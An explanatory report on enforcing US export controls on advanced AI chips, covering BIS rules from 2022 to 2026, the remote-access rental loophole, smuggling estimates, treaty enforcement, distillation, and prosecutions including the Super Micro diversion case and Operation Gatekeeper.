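# Enforcing technology controls against smugglers and covert state programmes

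## What technology controls are and who works outside them

Technology controls are rules that keep certain goods, software and know-how away from certain buyers, places or uses. Governments have applied them for decades to nuclear equipment, missile parts and dangerous pathogens, and since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence. Most of these items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A vacuum pump can serve a food factory or a uranium enrichment plant, and the same chip can run a video recommendation system or help design a missile. A total ban would block too much lawful trade, so officials have to distinguish between buyers, which causes much of the difficulty in enforcement.

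Technology controls come in two kinds. The first is the national export control, a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how to certain places or buyers, or for certain uses, without a licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls for dual-use goods. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled US goods without a licence.

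An international agreement forbids or limits an activity. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapon but has no inspectorate. For AI, agreements of this sort are still proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals and finds that they rely largely on controlling hardware.

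Export controls bind companies and people, while international agreements bind governments. A court can fine or imprison those who break an export control if it can reach them, but it cannot imprison a government that breaks an agreement.

### The path of a lawful AI server

Suppose a Malaysian company orders servers with Nvidia chips for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. Nvidia designs the chips but does not make them. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*, the foundries TSMC, of Taiwan, and Samsung, of South Korea, produce the silicon wafers, while SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory. The processor and memory are then joined into one unit, a step called advanced packaging, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the product. The chips then go to a server maker, and often on through a distributor or a system integrator, a firm that sets up whole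 installations for clients. Nvidia sells directly to all three types of firm, so it may never deal with the company that uses the servers.

US law continues to apply to the goods along this path. BIS regulates exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Whether a move needs a licence generally depends on the item, destination, end user and end use.

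The first check comes at the foundry, where BIS presumes that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless the firms involved can show otherwise. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have such chips made abroad. The Malaysian shipment then needs a licence because of its destination. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, requires one for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Diversion is the movement of goods from their declared buyer, place or use to a forbidden one. If an American cloud company had ordered the same servers for the same building, the seller would have had to report the sale, but the destination would not have triggered a licence requirement.

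The duty continues after delivery. If the Malaysian owner later sells the servers to another buyer in Malaysia, the sale is an in-country transfer and may need its own licence. A change in who uses the servers remotely may also need one. The new rule requires a licence when a data centre provides large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of combined chip speed. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

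The seller relies mostly on the Malaysian company's own assurance that it is what it appears to be. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises sellers to obtain a signed certificate from the customer naming the end user and the intended use, and a written statement from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the building has the infrastructure to run the machines. The only step that does not rely on documents is a visit by the supplier or an independent auditor, which the guidance describes as a best practice rather than a duty. BIS can also carry out an end-use check, a visit or enquiry to confirm that exported goods are in the place the buyer declared and are being used as declared.

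Even licences for sales to China depend partly on the buyer's promises. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips. One condition is that the receiving company will screen its own customers to keep forbidden parties from using the chips remotely.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

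*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes computing power as detectable, excludable (an authority can withhold it) and quantifiable in ways that a model's abilities and training data are not.

Withholding advanced chips is possible because so few firms can make them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of market concentration, divides a chip into logic, memory and packaging, which manufacturers produce with design software, lithography and fabrication tools. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC fabricates nearly all advanced logic and dominates the packaging, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and that the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. By contrast, a buyer can often get a machine tool or a common microcontroller from dozens of suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory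 for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years.

The chips are hard to hide in large numbers because of their bulk and power use. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to about ten kilowatts. A single chip fits in a suitcase, and small-time smugglers have moved a few at a time, but ten thousand need a building, industrial cooling and about ten megawatts of power. BIS tells sellers to apply extra scrutiny to data centres of ten megawatts and above.

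Software is easier to move secretly than physical goods. The weights of an AI model, the numbers that training produces, fit on a few storage drives, and the owner may not notice that they have been copied because the original stays in place. The United States put certain model weights on its control list in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and removed the entry in November 2026. Control works better where a company sells software openly and keeps records. In July 2025 an American supplier of chip-design software accepted a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures over unlawful exports to a Chinese entity on the Entity List. Knowledge is even harder to control than software, since an engineer can carry it across a border without a customs form.

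The advantage of controlling hardware may not last. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls chips a strong point of control but adds that the types of hardware AI development needs could change. The amount needed is already falling. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that the computing required to train a model to any fixed level of ability falls by roughly a factor of three a year on the most demanding benchmarks. At that rate, a training run that takes ten thousand chips today would take fewer than four hundred in three years, which would be much easier to buy unnoticed and to house.

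### Smugglers, state buyers and hidden programmes

An extralegal actor is a person, firm or state body that pursues a controlled technology outside the rules meant to bind it. These actors can have very little in common.

Some traders smuggle controlled goods to resell them at a mark-up. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, suggests that controlled chips can resell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Its central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one H100 chip) into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. These traders fear prison, seizure of the goods and the loss of a supplier, but only where American law or a cooperating government can act against them. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China.

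Traders can hide the real buyer. Many use a front company, which buys goods for someone else and conceals that buyer's identity, or transshipment, which means sending goods through a third country on the way to their destination. Transshipment is lawful in itself, and most of it is innocent. In one case summarised by Morrison Foerster, US prosecutors charged four people with ordering AI chips through a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which had no legitimate role in the chip industry, and with using fake contracts that named end users in Malaysia and Thailand. The indictment also cites nearly $4 million in wire transfers from China. Payments and marketing both leave a trail, and journalists can find a reseller through the marketing it uses to attract customers.

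Networks that buy for a state need specific parts, such as Western electronics for a missile maker or a particular valve for an enrichment plant, and getting the part matters more than the price. Individual agents fear arrest when they travel. The danger to the network as a whole is exposure, because it has to build a new channel once BIS lists a front company or a supplier becomes suspicious. These buyers can conceal the customer and the purpose, and they have an advantage over chip smugglers because many of the parts are cheap, ordinary and needed in small numbers. The pattern of their purchases is harder to hide, and an investigator who sees enough of the orders together may be able to work out what they are for.

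A government runs a covert programme when it develops a restricted technology and hides or denies the work. It wants the capability itself and enough time to finish, and it fears discovery while sanctions or an air strike could still stop the work. It can conceal far more than any smuggler, because it can make the work a state secret, close off a site, punish staff who talk and turn inspectors away. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and ran a very large biological weapons programme in breach of it, which Russia's president acknowledged only in 1992. Iraq pursued undeclared uranium enrichment in the 1980s while under IAEA safeguards, and inspectors uncovered the extent of the effort after the 1991 Gulf War. Their size makes such programmes vulnerable. They employ a great many people, any of whom may defect, and they often have to import what the country cannot make.

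These groups are hard to separate in practice. A trader may not know or ask whether the final buyer is a games studio or a military laboratory. Governments can also enable evasion by doing nothing. In its November 2026 rule, BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements.

### Evasion and avoidance

Evasion breaks a rule, for example with a false end-user certificate, while avoidance uses a gap in the rule. For AI chips, the clearest example of avoidance has been renting them. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could therefore generally rent time on the same chips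 in a third country. Exceptions included cases where the seller knew that the chips would train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

Companies can also sell to China legally by designing chips to fit the controls. Nvidia developed the H20 to stay within the American limits of the time, and by Epoch AI's figures China imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States required a licence for it in April 2025. Those imports amounted to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, a third of Epoch AI's central estimate for everything smuggled through 2025.

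More investigators can reduce evasion, but only a new rule can stop a lawful rental. BIS said in its press release (2026) that the November rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, and does not cover rentals below the threshold.

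It is also not always clear whether a past act was lawful. The same rule contains statements about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster calls those statements contestable. A data-centre owner who believed in 2025 that the business was lawful avoidance may still have to argue that it was.

### The tasks of enforcement

Enforcing a technology control involves eight tasks, roughly in this order.

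1. Reach: settling whom the rule binds, and for which acts. It fails when the thing that matters falls outside the legal definition, as rented computing did for years.
2. Trace: following goods from the seller to the real user. It fails when every firm in a chain checks the next buyer's papers and nobody checks the last buyer's building.
3. Deter: making the likely penalty outweigh the gain. It fails when the authorities catch few offenders, or catch only the couriers while the organisers live beyond their reach.
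4. Locate: confirming where goods are after the sale, through end-use checks or, for chips, location verification, a technical check of roughly where a chip is, usually by timing its replies to servers at known places. It fails if the chip is offline, or if the inspector arrives after the goods have gone.
5. Find: searching for undeclared facilities, the sites that nobody has reported to the authority that monitors the rule. States do this partly by national technical means, their own satellites and sensors, and it fails when a site is small enough to pass for an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to become unworkable before the others they studied, as the number of chips needed for a violation shrinks.
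6. Judge: deciding whether scattered evidence adds up to a covert programme. Analysts can miss a real one, as they did with much of Iraq's nuclear work before 1991, or see one that does not exist, as American and British intelligence did in Iraq in 2003.
7. Inspect: getting people inside a site that a government or company would prefer to keep closed. It fails when the host refuses, stalls until the rooms are empty, or has honest secrets that it will not risk showing.
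8. Respond: doing something about a violation once the evidence is in. It fails when the governments that would have to act dispute the finding, or accept it and decide that acting would cost them too much.

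## Working out whom a rule can reach

American export controls apply primarily to goods. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes and enforces, cover items made in the United States, wherever they are and whoever owns them. A trader in the Malaysian state of Johor who has never dealt with an American can therefore need the US government's permission to sell an American-made server to a neighbouring firm.

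### How American law applies to foreign goods

Goods made abroad generally fall under the regulations if controlled American components make up more than 25 per cent of their value, or more than 10 per cent if they are going to one of a few heavily sanctioned countries. Lawyers call a share at or below the limit *de minimis*, meaning too small to matter.

The foreign direct product rule goes much further, because it depends on how a product is made. It covers certain foreign goods made with American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made that way. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so a processor designed in Shanghai and made by TSMC in Taiwan can need an American licence even if it contains no American parts.

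BIS worked out how to use the direct product rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. It put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC kept making Huawei's chips because they were not American goods. A year later BIS extended the rule to chips that foundries make for Huawei with American tools, and TSMC stopped taking the company's orders. BIS has since treated other chip designers the same way. In October 2023 it listed two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, with a "footnote 4" designation. A foundry needs a licence to send these entities the chips it has made for them, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

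Foundries comply because they need American machines, spare parts and customers. But American officials have been careful about using the rule against allies. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended it to more chipmaking equipment but exempted shipments from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that cooperate on controls. They have relied largely on persuading the Dutch government to restrict exports of the most important machines, which the Dutch firm ASML makes.

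### Where enforcement stops

The United States may have jurisdiction over a server in Shenzhen but be unable to try its seller, because a federal criminal trial cannot begin without the defendant, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Crosby v. United States* (1993). Prosecutors can indict a person who lives in China, but the two countries have no extradition treaty, and Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens. It also forbids anyone in China to give evidence in a foreign criminal case without official approval. Reselling controlled chips is not a crime there, so the local police have no reason to open their own case.

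Prosecutors must then wait for the suspect to travel, and an arrest in a third country brings its own difficulties. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both places. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at Washington's request in December 2018. The case arose from business with Iran, on which Canada no longer had comparable sanctions. The judge let it proceed in 2020 because the American charge was fraud against a bank, which is also a crime in Canada. China detained two Canadians within days of the arrest and released them in September 2021, on the day Meng went free under an agreement with American prosecutors.

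BIS can also act without an arrest, by adding a firm to the Entity List or by issuing an order that bars it from American goods. These measures hurt a large manufacturer that depends on American suppliers much more than a trader who can quickly register another company.

American officials cannot inspect a warehouse in Malaysia, or anywhere else abroad, without the host government's agreement. Since October 2022, BIS's stated policy has been that if a government blocks end-use checks, it may tighten restrictions on the companies concerned, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. The threat works best on governments that want American technology, and even close allies have refused to go along with American controls. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment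 for a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered a subsidiary of an American company to deliver its compressors anyway, and the administration lifted the sanctions that November.

Southeast Asian governments have so far been more accommodating. Singapore's government has said that it does not condone firms using their links with the country to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). But American export law is not Singaporean law, and when Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, the charge was fraud, for allegedly deceiving the suppliers about where the servers would go. Malaysia has gone further and since July 2025 has required its own permit for the export or transit of American AI chips. In November 2026 its trade minister told data-centre operators that they should comply with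 the new American rules (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). Malaysia had by then attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, which gives it a strong reason to stay on good terms with the United States, but also a reason not to scrutinise its customers too closely.

### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied to processors that exceeded limits on both processing speed and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia lowered the bandwidth and sold China the A800 and H800, which kept most of the processing power of the restricted models.

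BIS responded a year later with the October 2023 rule, which dropped interconnect bandwidth as a test, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* describes. The rule instead used two measures. The first, total processing performance, is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second divides that figure by the chip's area, and was meant to catch firms that might combine many small chips that each stayed under the limit. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November of that year.

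The same rule covered buyers who moved abroad by requiring a licence for advanced chips going to any company that was headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent was, even if the chips were shipped to a third country. This made it very important where a company was registered. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of diverting chips, passed to a newly formed Singapore owner three weeks after BIS tightened the controls (*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

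Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit within the new limits. The chip performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would have needed a licence. It also has a large, fast memory, which matters more than computing speed when a company runs a finished model for its users. In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 after all.

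A month later, in May 2025, the Trump administration itself created a gap in the controls by announcing that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had issued that rule in January 2025 as a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and it had absorbed the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. After the announcement, exporters could no longer be sure that the older requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS published guidance that it did, as Wise explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*. There is no public count of the chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought in the year between. The guidance also let data centres keep using the chips they already had and have their servers serviced, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

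In January 2026, before that guidance, the administration had relaxed the controls. BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which scores six to seven times as high as the H20. According to the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, and the exporter must show that the sales will not take foundry capacity away from American buyers. These conditions protect American supply, but the change also means that a good deal of the computing power BIS was trying to keep from Chinese companies abroad could now go to China itself with a licence.

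### What the November 2026 rule changes

The January 2026 policy makes licensed buyers in China screen their own remote customers, but like the earlier rules, it left Chinese companies largely free to rent chips in third countries. For example, Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. Carnegie also counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

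The November rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", still does not treat renting out computing time as an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes it as narrowing the agency's old position on cloud computing without fully reversing it. BIS instead controls the chips used to provide the service. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers them needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to supply computing power above the rule's threshold to Chinese companies or others the rule covers. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape the rule by deliberately not asking.

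This part of the rule applies worldwide. The threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance equals about 330 B200s. Tencent's Japanese contract is about 45 times that size, and Japan is not one of the five countries that now need a licence for the chips themselves.

BIS also anticipated some ways round the threshold. An operator cannot avoid it by splitting a large customer's work among several buildings, because the rule adds together "linked data centers" that share work over a network. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not help either, because, as Morrison Foerster points out, the *de minimis* allowance does not apply when the parties know of the forbidden use.

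Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that has already filled its halls with chips would be affected only when it ordered more, so the threat should weigh heavily on companies that plan to expand and much less on others.

In Southeast Asia the rule affects both the supply of chips and the demand for them. Local companies now need a licence to import advanced chips, and many had been counting on tenants who trigger a separate licence requirement. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Malaysia alone attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and investors and lenders are now reassessing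 projects in Johor that depend on Chinese demand, as Mustaffa (2026) reported in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. Some of the business may pass to American cloud companies, which are exempt from the new country-based licence.

### Chinese-owned firms inside the United States

A company that sells chips to a Chinese-owned firm in California has not exported anything, so it generally does not need a licence unless it knows that the goods will leave the country unlawfully. McGuire calls this a loophole and gives the example of Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Suppliers could sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence, and Aivres was reportedly a primary supplier to Megaspeed. Sending the servers on to Singapore is an export, but before November 2026 it did not need a licence if the recipient appeared to be a Singaporean company. BIS now requires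 a licence for such shipments, but generally still does not require one for domestic sales to Chinese-owned firms.

Chinese companies can also still rent chips inside the United States, for the same reason. American data centres supply about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips, according to a Center for Technology and Statecraft report that Rogelberg (2026) describes in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*. The report attributes most of this to ByteDance, the founder of TikTok. It expects ByteDance to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American providers by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Some of that capacity may serve TikTok's American business rather than a Chinese AI laboratory. One reason the share is not larger, the Carnegie Endowment suggests, is that American agencies can collect intelligence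 more easily on computers inside the country.

BIS did try to cover corporate families, though only for exports. For years, a legally separate subsidiary of a company on the Entity List could buy American goods unless BIS listed the subsidiary too. In September 2025 the agency issued its affiliates rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any company in which listed parties together own at least half. BIS would no longer have had to list each new subsidiary by name, but every exporter would have had to investigate who owns its customers.

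BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect. The suspension followed a trade truce between Presidents Trump and Xi, in which China also paused new controls on rare earths. Under the suspension notice, the rule was due to return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again, so an exporter needs to check whether it is in force before relying only on the names in the list. Even when in force, the rule would not have covered a sale to Aivres in California.

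### Whether tighter rules help

Supporters of the November rule think loopholes have been a large part of the problem. John Moolenaar, who chairs the congressional Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such gaps for years. McGuire also welcomes the rule and wants Congress to go further. The AI Overwatch Act would write the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, so that an administration could not relax it. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips are.

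The figures support this side's argument. If ByteDance's 60,000 chips are most of the American 13 per cent, then Chinese companies are renting roughly half a million Blackwell chips worldwide, or more than a million H100-equivalents. This is a rough calculation from a very uncertain number. Still, Epoch AI's central estimate for everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggling would have to grow enormously to replace the rentals, and the main customers are large companies with shareholders, lenders and foreign business to protect. Tencent, for example, can sign a billion-dollar rental contract in Japan much more easily than it can buy the same number of chips on the black market in Shenzhen.

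Opponents reply that buyers adapt. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips that were probably still reaching Chinese users, including through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. Kondi attributes this partly to poor coordination between jurisdictions, which a stricter American rule does not fix by itself. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft report, told Rogelberg that smuggling networks would probably have to shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. These places have capable customs services, but smugglers could hide shipments among their large volume of lawful trade.

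The other worry is that export controls will lead China to build its own chips sooner. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that the controls give Chinese competitors a protected market. He is partly right, since a company that cannot buy from Nvidia will spend more with Huawei. But China was pursuing self-sufficiency anyway, and in 2025 its officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip even after Washington had agreed to license it. Chinese chips also remain considerably weaker than American ones, which is why Chinese companies still go to such trouble to use Nvidia's.

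On balance, closing the rental gap will probably reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers over the next few years if BIS refuses most of the licences. That is a big condition, because the rule provides for case-by-case review, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* predicts that American policy will settle between strict enforcement and bargaining with Beijing.

### Distillation

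A Chinese developer can also benefit from American chips without buying or renting any, through distillation. The developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

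Export law does little to restrict foreigners' remote use of an American company's model, because the model's weights stay on the company's server and only text crosses the border. BIS has long held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server is not an export if the user cannot download the software, as Wiley Rein explains.

Distillation is a common technique and is not itself illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of their models to build competitors, so a customer who distils one may be in breach of contract. The company can close the account or sue, but a judgment from a California court is hard to collect in China. *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (International Business Times, 2026) reports a warning from American officials that some forms of distillation might infringe intellectual property. That would not be easy to establish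 under copyright law, which generally protects human authorship, because a model's answers may have none. Prosecutors could more readily pursue crimes such as using stolen identities to open accounts, but they would still have to find the account holder and bring that person to court.

### Treaties and consent

A treaty binds only the states that have agreed to it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council can impose duties on every member. In 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. But the Council's authority also rests on consent, since states accepted it when they joined the United Nations.

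A state that joins a treaty can usually leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a government to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day, because 89 days of the earlier notice had already passed. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

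Under general treaty law, a country that leaves a treaty is still responsible for its earlier violations. But while it is a member, it can lawfully train engineers, buy civilian reactors and build enrichment plants under inspection, then withdraw much closer to a nuclear weapon than when it joined.

No police force enforces these agreements. The IAEA's inspectors can examine records and take samples, but they cannot arrest a minister or seize a centrifuge. If the agency's board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the matter to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention also go to the Council. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction.

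Governments that want to stop a country outside a treaty therefore turn to the goods it has to import. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on which equipment its members should control. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each member applies them to its own companies through its own export law.

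## Tracing diverted AI chips

Even when export law clearly covers a shipment, investigators have to show where the goods went and who knew they were being diverted. Diverting a server tends to leave two sets of records. One describes a lawful sale to a customer in, say, Malaysia. The other describes what really happened, and smugglers cannot avoid creating it because they have to pay each other and tell a driver where to take the crates. Much of the investigators' work is finding discrepancies between the two.

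Purchase orders show who ordered the goods and how many. Bank transfers often point to the real buyer, since a front company rarely has hundreds of millions of dollars of its own. Customs entries and freight bills give the route, although a smuggler can misdescribe the contents of a shipment. Messages are usually the best evidence of what people knew. A site visit can establish whether the machines are in the building, if the visitor checks that they are real.

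Some of the details in the cases below come from guilty pleas. Many more are allegations that no jury has yet considered, and others are inferences that journalists and researchers drew from trade data.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds AI servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, a board member and the senior vice-president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant.

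The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, from which they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. On this account, the paperwork matched the goods until the repacking, but the claim that Company-1 would use them was false.

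Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. In March prosecutors expressly alleged diversion for only part of that, at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often conflate the two figures, but a sale to an intermediary does not show where every server ended up. Prosecutors have since made the larger claim themselves, saying in December that Liaw and Chang helped divert "over approximately $2.5 billion" worth, as quoted in *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees* (Ehsan, 2026).

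As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of managing the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for what it was buying. Prosecutors say one auditor was off site "entertaining himself" when he should have been at an inspection, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*.

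Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers for auditors to see where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases, including at a rented warehouse that Super Micro audited in August 2025. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department check that December, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Nobody expects a server in a warehouse to be running, which made the deception harder to detect. But the storage itself should have looked odd, because AI chips lose value quickly and a company that really needed billions of dollars' worth of them would want to start using them.

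In March the Justice Department described some of its evidence but did not explain what first drew its attention. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the other broker working on the replicas, and prosecutors cite encrypted messages about quantities, delivery points in China and ways of deceiving the compliance team. Encryption protects messages in transit, but investigators can still read them on a seized phone or get them from someone who cooperates. The payments passed through banks in New York, which helps explain why prosecutors there have the case.

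On 8 December 2026 prosecutors obtained a new indictment that replaced the earlier one. It adds a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleges that the defendants acted partly for Megaspeed, the Singapore firm suspected of diverting chips, and for its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors say Shao financed the purchases, coordinated the shipments and used his own companies to hide the real customers. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

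The new indictment also quotes messages that bear on what Liaw knew. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in about late February 2025, and Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Super Micro's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If that is right, the hold stopped an order in Megaspeed's name but did not prevent Megaspeed from trying again through another company.

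Super Micro says that it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025 and that Megaspeed "was never a customer or end user". Ehsan points out that this denial covers only direct sales to Megaspeed. In a statement quoted by The Stack, the company also says that the alleged conduct broke its own rules and that its current senior leaders did not know about it.

So far only Sun has admitted guilt. In October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His plea does not prove the case against anyone else, though he could be an important witness. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to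 the defence (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang and Shao are still at large, and American officials believe Shao is in China.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The evidence is stronger in an earlier, smaller case, in which Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced the pleas two months later as part of Operation Gatekeeper. According to court documents, Hsu and others knowingly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them, and Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers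 that originated in China.

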